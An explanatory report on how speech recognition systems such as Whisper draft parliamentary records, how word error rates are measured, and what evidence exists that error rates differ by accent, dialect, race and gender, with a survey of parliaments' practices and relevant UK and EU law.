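# Speech recognition errors and fairness between speakers in AI-drafted records of debate

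## What is an official record of debate, and how does a machine draft one?

An official record of debate is the report that a parliament publishes of what its members said in the chamber and in committee. Many parliaments in the Westminster tradition call it Hansard, after the nineteenth-century London printer Thomas Curson Hansard, though the UK and Scottish Parliaments formally call it the Official Report. For most of its history, people wrote the whole record. A growing number of parliaments now produce the first draft with speech recognition systems, which turn recorded speech into text, and a human editor works from that draft. These systems make more errors with some accents and dialects than with others, so the first draft is less accurate for some members. Whether that difference remains in the published record depends on the later steps of production.

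### What the record is for

The usual standard is a "substantially verbatim" report, which UK Parliament's *About Hansard (the Official Report)* explains as what members said, without repetitions and obvious mistakes. A longer definition dates from a select committee of 1893, according to Westminster Brief's *The History of Hansard*, and Erskine May, the standard treatise on British parliamentary procedure, adopted it. The treatise's wording, reproduced in Feldman's *Unfit for Hansard?* (2025), lets editors cut redundancies as long as the report "leaves out nothing that adds to the meaning of the speech" or helps to show the member's reasoning.

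That leaves a good deal to judgement, and parliaments exercise it differently. The Scottish Parliament's editors try to keep the "flavour of the speech", according to its *About the Official Report*. Under the Parliament of Australia's *Hansard Mission Statement*, speeches in the chamber should be readable, with minimal alterations, while committee witnesses' exact words should by and large be kept, even where they are confusing or ungrammatical. The same sentence could therefore be recorded differently in the chamber and in a witness's evidence to a committee.

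Courts, members of Parliament and historians all use the official record. In *Pepper v. Hart* (1992), English judges relaxed the old rule against consulting Hansard when interpreting a statute, according to a paper from the Canadian Institute for the Administration of Justice (CIAJ). A minister's explanation of an ambiguous clause can now affect how a judge reads it. Members use the record to establish what a minister told the House. Ministers correct roughly 100 inadvertent errors a year, a figure quoted in the House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Correcting the record* (2023), and a correction makes sense only against a fixed text of the original statement. The archive, which also matters to historians, goes back to 1803. In *The record that cannot fail*, Paul Hood, head of publishing at the House of Commons, reports growing demand from researchers and journalists who want to analyse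 it by computer.

Parliaments have differed on whether the official report is authoritative. In 1949 the Speaker of the Commons told Winston Churchill that "official" described the reporters' appointment and that there was "no authoritative matter" in what they wrote (Hansard, *HC Deb 17 February 1949 vol 461 cc1347-50*). The Scottish Parliament, however, treats its report as authoritative once the period for corrections has ended. Members can also check the text against the recording, and Feldman mentions one who raised a point of order in the Commons because the two differed.

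### One minute of speech, from microphone to publication

Suppose a member speaks for one minute, or about 150 words. A microphone picks up their voice along with other sounds in the room, such as heckling, coughs and the rustle of the next speaker's notes.

Software then cuts the sound into pieces. Italy's Chamber of Deputies works with segments of, for example, five minutes, according to *Semi-automated production of verbatim reports of sittings using automatic speech recognition* (2024) from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments. The recogniser may need smaller pieces. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), by Radford, Kim and colleagues, introduced Whisper, an openly available system from OpenAI. Whisper processes sound in thirty-second windows, so the member's minute fills two. It predicts time markers along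 with the words, and the program uses these to decide where the next window starts, so a bad transcription of one window can cause errors in the next.

Speaker attribution attaches a name to each piece of text the recogniser produces. A Canadian design published by the IPU starts from a log of who spoke when and in which language, but allows automatic diarization, which separates voices by their sound, to replace the log. Chile's Chamber of Deputies uses diarization for up to six participants, according to the IPU's *AI transcription in parliaments*. Diarization can detect that a second person began to speak, but the software needs a seating plan, a log or stored voice profiles to identify that person. Early versions of Whisper wrote speakers' names unprompted because many of the transcripts in its training data contained them. The names were plausible but nearly always wrong, and Radford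 and colleagues used further training to stop this. Human reporters also misattribute remarks. In 2008 Hansard credited a shouted obscenity to an MP who, according to press accounts, had not shouted it, and the Speaker had the remark struck out.

Some parliaments add a step in which software corrects the draft. The software may use a simple list of names and legislative terms, which Brazilian staff described in a presentation for ParlAmericas (2026), a network of legislatures in the Americas. It can also be a large language model instructed to repair punctuation, grammar and garbled phrases. Hansard's editor, Jack Homer, told Hood that "intelligent editing" of machine transcripts had "great potential". But a language model that receives only the text cannot check a word against the sound, whatever its instructions. If the recogniser has produced a fluent sentence that the member never spoke,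 the text contains no sign of the mistake.

The draft then goes to human editors. At Westminster, a reporter prepares a short stretch of debate, a subeditor refines it, and the text appears online about three hours after the speech, according to Harry Eagles, a linguistics student who visited the Hansard office. The full daily edition follows the next morning. Both editors apply the "substantially verbatim" standard. With a machine draft, they compare a finished-looking text with the recording instead of composing one from what they hear.

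Members can ask for changes, within limits. Under the rules in UK Parliament's *Making a correction to Hansard*, an MP who got a fact wrong may correct it through a point of order or in writing, but may not add information or continue the argument. The written route was for ministers until April 2024, when the Commons opened it to all members, according to an announcement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th April 2024* (2024). In the Scottish Parliament, members and witnesses have 20 working days to point out reporters' mistakes, but may not alter the meaning of what they said, according to Scottish Parliament's *Corrections and changes to the Official Report*. Everyone has the same deadline, so a speaker whose text contains more errors has more to find in the same time.

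### How a recogniser turns sound into words

Whisper is a convenient example. Chile's deputies rely on it, and Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, counted about 4.6 million downloads a month, eight times as many as its nearest open rival, although newer models are more accurate. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet and the transcripts that accompanied it. Most of this material was in English.

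The system has two halves, both neural networks. One of them, the encoder, processes the sound. Software first divides the thirty seconds into short overlapping slices, with a new one starting every hundredth of a second, and measures how much energy each slice contains in 80 frequency bands (128 in the latest large version). The encoder converts these measurements into 1,500 vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Each vector represents a fiftieth of a second of sound, adjusted for the sound before and after it.

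The decoder produces the text, one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(next token | the sound, the tokens already written)

In the simplest setting, the program picks the most probable token, adds it to the text and runs the decoder again, until the most probable token is a marker that ends the passage. Radford and colleagues call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model". Like the model behind a chatbot, it predicts what comes next in a text, but it uses the audio as well as the preceding text.

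Suppose the draft so far reads "I am grateful to my right honourable". In parliamentary prose the next word is nearly always "friend", so the speech recogniser gives "friend" a high probability even before taking the audio into account. Clear audio of a different word will outweigh this, but muffled audio may not. An accent that hardly occurs in the training recordings can have the same effect as a poor microphone, because several words fit the sound about equally well and the recogniser picks the one that is most usual in text.

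In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) measured how often speech recognition systems replace a spoken word with a more expected one. They generated 700 sentences with a synthetic voice, each containing an unexpected word that sounds much like an expected one, such as "white lice" in a context that calls for "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 cases, or 22%. Qwen2-Audio, which joins Whisper's encoder to a full-sized large language model, did so in 251 cases, or 36%. Because the sentences were designed to provoke this error, the percentages don't show how often it occurs in ordinary speech. But both systems used the same encoder, which suggests that the stronger language model caused the higher rate. When the researchers disrupted parts of Whisper's encoder with signals from white noise, Whisper wrote the spoken word correctly in 130 of the 153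 cases, so the encoder must also favour likely words to some extent.

Information about what people usually say helps a recogniser identify many words that the sound leaves in doubt. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, compared three generations of recogniser: one that maps sound to letters with no language model, Whisper's generation, and the newest, which has a large language model as its decoder. On short prompts that Americans of various backgrounds had recorded on their phones, the first kind got roughly a third of the words wrong, the largest Whisper model 8% and the best of the newest systems 5%. Some of that gap is due to training data, because the oldest system learned to transcribe only from audiobooks.

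Silence is the extreme case. With no speech to go on, "the prior takes over", in Zolkepli's words, and the decoder produces fluent text because its training rewarded that. Text that corresponds to nothing in the audio is called hallucination. Whisper has a marker for "no speech here", but *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) explains that the same decoder has to choose this marker over sentences that also look probable. A recent Whisper model wrote words for 62% of 42 clips of empty-room noise. Zolkepli found only 4 clear failures in 8,000 clips from the European Parliament, compared with more than half of the clips in a collection of noisy YouTube audio. But the parliamentary clips came from a curated speech collection, and Zolkepli warns that such collections hide the problem because the people who prepare them cut out the stretches where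 nobody is talking. A live feed from a chamber includes those stretches, such as the wait for a vote.

### Scoring a draft: the word error rate

To measure how good a draft is, researchers compare it with a reference transcript, a careful human transcript of exactly what the speaker said. They line up the two texts so as to need the fewest possible changes, and count three kinds of error. A substitution (S) is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion (D) is a missing word, and an insertion (I) is a surplus word. With N for the number of words in the reference, the word error rate is

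(S + D + I) / N

Here is an invented sentence with one error of each kind.

| Reference | I | will | not | support | a | cut | to | – | rural | bus | funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | I | will | – | support | a | cut | to | the | rural | bus | funds |
| Error | | | D | | | | | I | | | S |

The reference has ten words, so the rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30%. The formula counts the missing "not" and the extra "the" equally, although only the missing "not" reverses the member's position.

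The rate can exceed 100%, so it is not a share of the words spoken. N counts only the words in the reference, but a system can insert any number of words. If a member calls out "Hear, hear" and the draft reads "Thank you very much for watching", there are two substitutions and four insertions against two reference words, which gives a rate of 300%. Radford and colleagues recorded a rate of 225.8% for one of the smaller Whisper models on Mongolian.

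A parliament's published record is unsuitable as the reference for counting errors because editors have removed speakers' repetitions. If a machine draft faithfully included them, each one would count as an insertion error. Differences in spelling and layout also add to the count, since a plain comparison counts "you're" against "you are" as an error. Researchers therefore standardise both texts before counting, and on several datasets this step alone cut Whisper's measured error rate by as much as half. Error rates from studies that standardise differently are not strictly comparable.

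### Accent and dialect

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language. Most Scots pronounce the *r* in "card", and most people from the south-east of England do not. Both are saying the same word, and there is one correct way to write it, so a draft that has "cad" for either speaker contains an error.

A dialect has its own words and grammar as well. A Scottish member may say that a matter is "outwith" the committee's remit, where an English colleague would say "outside", or that a road "needs repaired" rather than "needs repairing". Many people speak standard English with a strong regional accent. The sounds are then unfamiliar to the recogniser but the words are ordinary, so the decoder's expectations about which words are likely will often help. With a dialect, the speaker's words may be improbable, and the same expectations make the decoder more likely to replace them. If a draft changes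 "outwith" to "outside" and the reference transcript keeps "outwith", the change is counted as a substitution error. No error is counted if the person who made the reference had already changed the word to "outside".

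## Which parliaments let AI draft the record, and what do they check?

Parliaments that draft their records with speech recognition generally have an editor check the draft before publication. They publish much less about how accurate the drafts are. A brief search of papers from the IPU, ParlAmericas and COSAC, the conference of European affairs committees in EU parliaments, found no parliament that has published error rates for different groups of speakers. The papers were in English and Portuguese, so figures may exist in other languages. Parliaments may also have unpublished figures.

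The exact number of parliaments that use AI to draft the record is unclear. In preliminary figures from the IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments*, 88% of parliaments reported using AI of some kind. In COSAC's *45th Bi-annual Report*, eleven chambers mentioned transcription when they described their tools, including the Italian and Polish Senates and the parliaments of Portugal and Spain, though some of the systems were still in development. The questionnaire does not seem to have offered transcription as a ready-made answer, so other chambers may use it without having mentioned it. Of 33 chambers, 26 chose accuracy or reliability as a main risk of AI tools in general.

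Some of this transcription never becomes part of an official record. As of 2025, about 250 people across Germany's parliament had used a Whisper tool to transcribe 2,344 hours of meetings, and committee members get minutes from it soon after a meeting (Albin, 2026). After transcribing, the tool uses replacement lists to correct names and technical terms. These lists can fix a name that the tool repeatedly gets wrong in the same way, but not an omission such as a missing "not".

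### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's House of Commons has described both its plan for AI drafting and the results. The plan is set out in *Automated speech recognition to support the transcription of parliamentary proceedings* (2024). An officer logs the speaker and the language, the recogniser then drafts a text from the recording, and a transcriber or "transeditor" corrects it against the audio. If the recogniser is out of service, the same person types the passage from scratch. The House hoped to save money and staff time, and to let members see their unedited transcripts sooner.

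It also listed possible problems. The system might produce hallucinations that "seem correct", use American spellings, or get the names of people and ridings (constituencies) wrong. An error in the log might attach some words to the wrong segment. The list does not mention accents, and the plan includes no measure of accuracy.

*AI-assisted speech transcription for parliamentary proceedings* (2024), a plan from the House of Commons of Canada, covers live text that people at a meeting read in an app. The House proposed to judge this text by its accuracy in each language and by whether the system picked the right language. It expected the system to favour English and sometimes to write in the wrong language. Comparing accuracy in English and French would amount to a fairness test between two groups of speakers, but the plan applies it only to the live text and not to the official record, which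 people will cite later.

By April 2026 the House was using the drafting system daily, and Frappier and Evraire (2026) reported the results to other parliaments in the Americas in *AI for Parliamentary Transcriptions*. The House had expected faster transcripts, less manual work and consistent gains across its publications. First drafts do arrive faster, but the output still "requires significant validation", editing effort "remains high", and results differ between chamber debates and committee meetings. Frappier and Evraire sum up by saying that AI "changes where the work happens".

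Some of the difficulty arises because speakers mix English and French, and because spoken French departs from the written standard. Many people drop the *ne* from negative sentences, for example. The House lets its editors decide whether the record should follow the spoken or the written form. Frappier and Evraire give no error rates for either language, so it isn't possible to tell whether francophone members' speeches take more of the editors' time.

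The House did set one requirement that protects French speakers. The recogniser must work in both official languages without relying on the interpreters' audio, so the draft of a French speech records the member's own words in French.

The UK House of Commons has given fewer details. In *House of Commons*, a written answer for the commission responsible for the House's administration, Smith (2025) confirmed that speech recognition supports Hansard's transcription and that officials were testing further uses of AI there. In 2026 Hood mentioned a "live beta project", a trial version in real use, that also helps with transcription. Neither says what share of the record starts as a machine draft or how many errors those drafts contain.

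The deadlines are much clearer. Hansard must appear after every sitting day and has done so without a break since 1909. According to Hood, the digital version must be live within three hours of the House rising, and the file for the printers must be ready before 6 a.m. The UK Parliament's *Hansard* website gives a looser public deadline of the next working day. The deadline is the same however poor the draft is, so if some members' speeches produce poor drafts more often, those speeches get a more hurried check unless a manager reassigns staff to compensate.

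Jack Homer, Hansard's editor, told Hood that the office adopts a tool only if it makes the work more efficient and the record better "without introducing new risks to its integrity". That is a demanding standard, but a new recogniser that made fewer errors in total and more for a handful of members would still pass if the office judged it only on the average.

### Chile, Angola, Fiji and Barbados

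The IPU quick guide on AI transcription, published in September 2025 for small and medium-sized parliaments, presents Chile, Angola and Fiji as success stories. The three parliaments have set up their systems very differently.

Chile's Chamber of Deputies runs the speech recogniser Whisper on its own computers during sittings. Whisper receives sound directly from the chamber and sends text to an editing platform every ten minutes. Editors identify the speakers and join the pieces together. The Secretary General can follow the debate on a live display. The Chamber now publishes its transcripts the same day.

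The IPU's *Transforming Parliaments* (2025), a summary of a webinar, reports the experience of Esteban Sanchez Rivera from the Chamber's IT department. Whisper gave high-quality results only when staff dealt with silences beforehand and tailored the model to local workflows and "speech patterns". The need to deal with silences fits Zolkepli's finding that Whisper invents text when nobody is talking. The need for tailoring implies that the model, as OpenAI released it, did not cope well enough with the way people speak in the Chamber. The summary has no error rates from before and after the tailoring, so we don't know how much the results improved or whether every deputy benefited.

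Angola's National Assembly uses a commercial system called Audimus, which transcribes an hour of audio in ten minutes. Editors correct the text in the same program. The main attraction is security, since the system works entirely offline and no recording leaves the building. According to the IPU, staff who used to transcribe by hand have moved to "higher-priority IT tasks". The IPU doesn't say how many people are left to check drafts against the audio, and it gives no error rate for Angolan Portuguese.

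In Fiji, members may speak English, Fijian or Hindi, and interpreters work live in booths. The AI system transcribes English for captions. If it always uses the English audio channel, the captions during a Hindi speech are a transcript of the interpreter's English. An error could come from the interpreter or the software, and viewers can't tell which from the captions. Staff can go back to the original-language channel for the official record. For recordings, Fiji's reporters use a separate commercial service, and committees use the dictation tool in Microsoft Office because parliament already had a licence for it.

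The IPU recommends that other multilingual parliaments transcribe the primary language first, then expand to others. This is practical because recognisers tend to be best in the languages with the most training data. Until the others are added, members who use the primary language get machine drafts and captions of their own words, while members who use other languages wait. Those who wait aren't necessarily worse off, because if a reporter types their speeches from the recording, they avoid the recogniser's errors.

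Barbados, which also took part in the webinar, had a large backlog of official records. Staff worked on each transcript in sequence, so one absence could hold up the whole process. Its parliament now has a remote system that drafts the text, applies "automated grammar improvement" and can share out proofreading internationally. Nearly all of the backlog was gone within ten months, which is better for every speaker than having no record. But many Barbadians speak a dialect with its own grammar, and a proofreader in another country may not know it. The grammar software could also change a dialect sentence before any editor sees it. The webinar summary doesn't mention either risk.

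Parliaments also differ in how they identify speakers. Canada and Estonia have staff log each speaker by hand, which the IPU considers the most accurate method. Bahrain and Brazil train software on members' voices. The software needs a voice sample from every member and has trouble telling similar voices apart. It works best for regular speakers. A member of the public who gives evidence to a committee once will probably have no stored sample, so staff have to identify that person another way.

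### Brazil's error rates

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has come closest to publishing the figures that a fairness check would need. Juliana Baldoni Figueiredo, who directs the department responsible for its official record, presented the Chamber's figures at the same meeting as the Canadians. *Artificial Intelligence and Smart Transcriptions* (Figueiredo, 2026) explains that the Chamber started with a Microsoft service in 2023 and moved to Whisper's large-v3 model in 2026. The software transcribes each four-minute segment of audio in a little over two minutes.

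The word error rate averages 25% and ranges from 8% to 50%. At 150 words a minute, a four-minute segment contains 600 words, so an editor would find about 150 errors in an average segment, 48 in one of the best and 300 in one of the worst. Figueiredo nevertheless estimates that productivity rose by about 20%, even with fewer staff.

Figueiredo doesn't describe the reference transcripts, and if staff used the edited, published record, these percentages are too high. The spread is wide either way, and Figueiredo attributes it to circumstances: whether the speech was in the chamber or in committee, how many members the body has, the phase of the meeting, whether it was a public hearing, and whether the legislative session was starting or ending.

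Figueiredo also reports a higher word error rate for women's voices, but gives no figure. Figueiredo's slide presents this as a pattern documented in the international literature and cites two academic studies, so it is unclear whether the Chamber measured the difference in its own recordings or expects it from research elsewhere. The causes listed on the slide include a shortage of women's voices in training data and heated debate with several people talking. The second cause depends more on the occasion than on the voice. If women in the Chamber spoke more often in the noisier meetings, their drafts would contain more errors even if the recogniser handled both sexes equally well.

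Figueiredo lists three remedies: mandatory human review of every text, scripts that correct proper names, and specialised word lists. The scripts and word lists help with certain words, whoever says them. They don't specifically help speakers whose voices the recogniser handles badly, so reviewers must close any gap between women and men.

The meeting's agenda, ParlAmericas' *Artificial Intelligence and Smart Transcriptions* (2026), includes "a gender perspective" and the prevention of bias among its aims but doesn't mention accents.

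People who work on official records know that accents cause trouble. Agyemang-Prempeh (2025), a committee reporter in Ghana's Parliament, writes in *Hansard in the Age of AI and New Media* that editors still need considerable time to check machine drafts, "especially with accents, interjections, or complex terminology", because most parliaments use general-purpose models without adapting them to parliamentary language. Volpe, describing a stenographers' directorate that is still experimenting with AI tools, lists accent and the mixing of languages among the causes of distortion in live transcription. Both are useful firsthand accounts, but neither includes measurements, so a parliament can't use them to work out whether an accent adds one error per page or twenty.

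### What the IPU advises parliaments to check

A parliament without much technical staff will probably start from the IPU's quick guide. It sets out five steps:

1. Run the audio through the system to get a rough draft with speakers and times.
2. Have trained editors review the draft against the original audio, correcting words, terminology, punctuation and speakers' names.
3. Apply the parliament's formatting rules.
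4. Have a senior editor or similar compare the final text with the audio again.
5. Publish and archive the transcript.

This procedure is careful because it compares the text with the recording twice, and a parliament that followed it fully would catch many errors. A later section covers how many errors editors actually catch. But each comparison deals with one text at a time, and none of the five steps includes recording how many errors were in each member's speech. An editor could correct twelve errors in one member's speech and three in another's without noting the difference. After a year, the parliament would still not know whether its recogniser worked worse for some members.

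The guide's plan for introducing a system has the same gap. It recommends a pilot in one committee or in "non-critical sessions", followed by gradual expansion and the monitoring of "performance and accuracy metrics". A single committee may have no members from the regions whose accents the recogniser transcribes least accurately, so a successful pilot could reveal little about accuracy for the rest of the house. Staff could find differences between groups by breaking the accuracy metrics down by speaker, but the guide doesn't suggest this. The words "accent", "dialect" and "bias" don't appear in its ten pages.

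The cost estimates, in US dollars, give an idea of how quickly a parliament can begin.

| Model | Time to set up | Set-up cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud subscription | 1–3 days | Up to $500 | $20–$150 a month for each user |
| Local server | 2–4 weeks | $5,000–$15,000 | Maintenance only |
| Live transcription on fast hardware | 4–6 weeks | $2,000–$8,000, plus software | Low |
| Broadcasting in several languages | 6–12 months | $150,000–$500,000 | Medium to high |

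On these estimates, a small parliament could have machine drafts within a week for less than the price of a laptop. The guide also lists training, upgrades, licences and integration with other systems as costs to budget for. It leaves out the cost of measuring accuracy. That work takes skilled labour because somebody has to prepare the reference transcripts, and with the cheapest model a proper test could easily cost more than the system.

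The IPU's longer *Guidelines for AI in parliaments* (2024), published nine months before the quick guide, do address bias. Staff from Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, the European Parliament and the IPU edited them. The contributors included Evraire from Canada and Sanchez from Chile, who have direct experience of these systems.

The chapter *Generic risks and biases* defines bias statistically, as errors that occur systematically "in one direction or for a subset of data". A speech recogniser that regularly makes more mistakes with one accent meets that definition. The IPU catalogue of biases in testing includes leaving some groups of users out of the tests and assuming that one model suits every group. Another IPU list defines "linguistic bias" as favouring certain linguistic styles, vocabularies or cultural references. All of these could apply to a machine draft, but the definitions are general,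 and their examples come from areas such as recruitment and medicine.

The IPU's guidelines mention transcription in a single line, in *Ethical principles*, which says parliaments should "be aware of biases in text translation and speech-to-text transcription". The same page recommends staff training, diverse project teams and a data ethics committee. The IPU's *Risks and challenges for parliaments* adds that parliaments should take a step-by-step approach and try out AI in a safe "lab" setting. None of this specifies which speakers to compare, how much audio to use, or how large a difference should stop a parliament from adopting a system. Awareness is a reasonable start for guidelines that cover every use of AI in a parliament, but the quick guide, which covers only transcription, was the natural place for these details.

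### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest obligations on "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk either because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or because its intended purpose is among the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Only the second route is relevant to a parliamentary record.

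Annex III has two entries under the heading "Administration of justice and democratic processes". The first, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers systems that help courts research and interpret the facts and the law, and apply the law to the facts. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives software that drafts judgments as an example. The second entry covers systems for influencing elections, as the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) explains. Speech recognition that transcribes a debate has neither purpose, so an EU parliament's drafting system is probably not high-risk.

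Such a system stays out of the category because of its purpose. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement makes no difference to classification. A parliament that published its drafts unedited would therefore be in the same position under Annex III as one that checked every word.

Identifying speakers by voice may need a separate legal assessment, because Annex III also covers biometrics. But any resulting obligations would concern the identification of people, and would not require a parliament to check whether its speech recogniser makes more errors with some accents.

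This reading could still change. The Commission presented the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, and there is no formal timetable for adoption, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), a summary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. The guidelines were still a draft when EPD wrote about them in September. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

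One of the two relevant duties in Britain's Equality Act 2010 is section 29, which prohibits discrimination by those who provide services or exercise public functions. Schedule 3 exempts any "function of Parliament" and functions connected with parliamentary proceedings, which seems to cover reporting the debates of the Commons or the Lords.

That exemption doesn't permit anything "to be done to or in relation to an individual" unless a House or one of its committees has resolved or otherwise deliberated on it. A member whose speeches were regularly garbled in the record might argue that this had been done to them individually without any such decision. The argument looks difficult, partly because British courts avoid questioning proceedings in Parliament.

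Section 149 contains the other duty, the public sector equality duty. It requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity, and subsection (2) extends this to other bodies when they exercise public functions. This gives an authority buying a speech recogniser a good reason to test it on different groups. But Schedule 18 exempts the House of Commons, the House of Lords, the Scottish Parliament and the Welsh assembly from subsection (2). It also exempts functions connected with proceedings in the Commons or the Lords, whoever carries them out.

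The second exemption is narrower for Scotland and Wales. Under Schedule 18 to the *Equality Act 2010*, it doesn't cover the functions of the Scottish Parliamentary Corporate Body or the Welsh Assembly Commission, the bodies that provide the two legislatures with staff and services. The Schedule doesn't mention official records, so it is unclear whether producing them counts as one of those functions. If it does, the equality duty may well apply, and the Scottish and Welsh legislatures would have an obligation that Westminster doesn't.

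Where the duty applies, the characteristics that section 149 protects, in Thomson Reuters' text of the Act, are age, disability, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. A higher error rate for women would fall within this list. Accent isn't listed, so it would matter only through its connection with one of these characteristics, most likely race, which in the Act includes ethnic and national origins. A recogniser that made more errors with Nigerian English would immediately raise the question of race, but one that made more errors with speakers from a single Scottish county might not.

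## How much do error rates differ between groups of speakers?

No parliament seems to publish error rates for different groups, so the evidence comes from interviews, sentences read into phones, video captions and broadcasts. Researchers have found gaps in almost all of these. In some tests one group has three times the error rate of another, and in others the rates are nearly equal. Non-native speakers and black Americans usually have the higher rates. Gender gaps tend to be smaller, and men have the higher rate more often than women, which is the opposite of what Brazil's Chamber of Deputies told other parliaments.

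Describing an error gap between two groups takes two numbers, the difference between their error rates and the ratio. If a recogniser gets 30% of words wrong for one group and 20% for another, the difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 1.5. If a better system lowers the rates to 6% and 3%, the difference shrinks to 3 points but the ratio rises to 2. Much of the disagreement about whether speech recognition is becoming fairer comes from quoting only one of these numbers.

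### Black and white Americans in 2020

The best-known measurement, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 black and 42 white speakers. Linguists had interviewed the black speakers in Washington, DC, in Rochester, New York, and in Princeville, a rural community in North Carolina. The white speakers lived in Sacramento and Humboldt County, California. The researchers extracted clips in which only the interviewee was talking and matched them between the two groups by clip length and the speaker's age and gender. This gave 2,141 clips for each group and 19.8 hours of audio in total.

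The error rate averaged 35% for black speakers, 1.8 times the 19% average for white speakers. All five systems made more errors for black speakers. Microsoft's was the most accurate, with error rates of 27% for black speakers and 15% for white speakers, and Apple's was the least accurate, with 45% and 23%. The transcript was close to useless, with an error rate above 50%, for 23% of the black speakers' clips but only 1.6% of the white speakers'. Black men had the highest error rate, 41%, compared with 30% for black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women.

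Error rates for black speakers varied widely by place. The median was 38% in Princeville but 20% in Rochester, not far above Sacramento's 18%. A linguist counted dialect features of African American English in 150 of the clips. These features were most frequent in Princeville and least frequent in Rochester, and clips with more of them tended to have higher error rates. Speech recognition might have made few errors for a black speaker from Rochester who used few of these features.

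Recognisers of that generation usually had an acoustic model, which related the recording to speech sounds, and a separate language model. Koenecke and colleagues tested each model to find out which was responsible for the difference in error rates.

For the language model, they measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model treats as plausible at each point in a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log P(word | the words before it))

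A model that gives every word a probability of one in fifty has a perplexity of 50. The companies' own language models were secret, so the researchers used public ones, including GPT-2, an early relative of the model behind ChatGPT. GPT-2's perplexity was 45 on the black speakers' transcripts and 55 on the white speakers', so the black speakers' words were easier to predict on average, perhaps because they used fewer different words (5,651 compared with 6,280). On this evidence, the language model should have been an advantage for the black speakers.

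To test the acoustic model, the researchers found 206 short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that a black and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age had both said. The words were identical, so only the sound could differ. Microsoft's error rates on these phrases were 13% for black speakers and 7% for white speakers, and Apple's were 28% and 12%. The averages across the five systems were 19% and 10%. The error rate for black speakers was still about twice that for white speakers, although the gap had narrowed to about 10 points because short, common phrases are easier to transcribe whoever says them.

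Both tests suggest that the gap comes from how the systems handle sound, but some of it could be regional, because all the black speakers lived in the east of the country and all the white speakers in California. The Princeville interviews were also older, on cassette tapes from 2004, which may have contributed to the gap. Koenecke and colleagues replied that error rates rose with the density of dialect features, and that the two Californian sites had similar rates although one is a state capital and the other is rural.

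The companies have replaced those systems since, so 35% and 19% are no guide to the rates a parliament would get today.

### Race and region since then

To rule out regional differences, researchers need black and white speakers from the same place. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) used recordings of 16 speakers from Washington State, four from each of four groups: black, white, Mexican American, and Yakama, a Native American people. Each speaker read a list of words, with each word filling the blank in the sentence "write ___ today". The researchers ran four commercial systems on these recordings in 2022.

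| System | White | Black | Yakama | Mexican American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 23% | 21% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 23% | 35% |
| Average | 15% | 20% | 21% | 23% |

The gap in error rates between black and white speakers averages 5 points, a ratio of about 1.3. IBM's system had no gap between these two groups and Amazon's had a gap of only 2 points, although Scott and colleagues call the gaps consistent across systems. With four people in each group, one unusual voice can noticeably shift an average.

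They attribute the errors mainly to vowels, such as those in "caught" and "cot", which many Americans no longer distinguish. Their own counts give limited support for this. Of the 1,854 errors Apple's system made with the black speakers, only 13 coincided with any of the three pronunciation features they tabulated. Some other aspect of the sound must account for most of the gap.

Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, tested four speech recognisers, including Whisper, on conversations between nurses and patients at home. According to a commentary, *Beyond Time Saved*, all four did significantly worse with black patients. The differences were largest in emotional and social language, which nurses listen for when they assess a patient.

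Researchers have paid less attention to regional accents in languages other than English. Jimenez and Kern (2026), in *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System*, uploaded recordings of 278 people from seven Latin American countries to YouTube, which has a single setting for all Spanish captions. The error rate ranged from 16% for Puerto Rico to 24% for Argentina, which is 1.5 times as high. Women's and men's rates were almost the same, at 20% and 21%.

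The differences between countries are hard to interpret. Once Jimenez and Kern accounted for how loud each recording was, no country differed significantly from Mexico, their point of comparison. Loudness could reflect how people in a country speak, or how far they sat from the microphone. The settings also differed, since the Mexicans were giving TEDx talks to an audience while volunteers elsewhere mostly read sentences from a script. The Puerto Rican sample consisted of five women. A parliament that compares members who use the same microphones would avoid most of these problems.

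Jimenez and Kern reproduce some older figures for English that are relevant to British parliaments. In 2017 Rachael Tatman measured an error rate of 55% for Scottish men in YouTube's captions and 30% for Californian men. In another test, of British and Irish dialects, Amazon's system had an error rate of 56% for women from Belfast and 40% for women from Cambridge, while Google's had rates of 19% and 16%. Both systems made more errors for the Belfast women, but the gap between the systems for those women, 37 percentage points, was much larger than either system's gap between the two cities.

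### Dutch speakers by age, region and first language

Researchers have studied Dutch speech recognition unusually closely because one collection of recordings covers children, teenagers, older people and non-native speakers. In *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Feng, Kudina and colleagues (2021) trained a recogniser on 483 hours of speech by adults from the Netherlands and tested it on these groups. Each person read aloud and also had a less rehearsed conversation with a machine.

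| Group | Reading aloud | Talking to a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Native teenagers | 18% | 35% |
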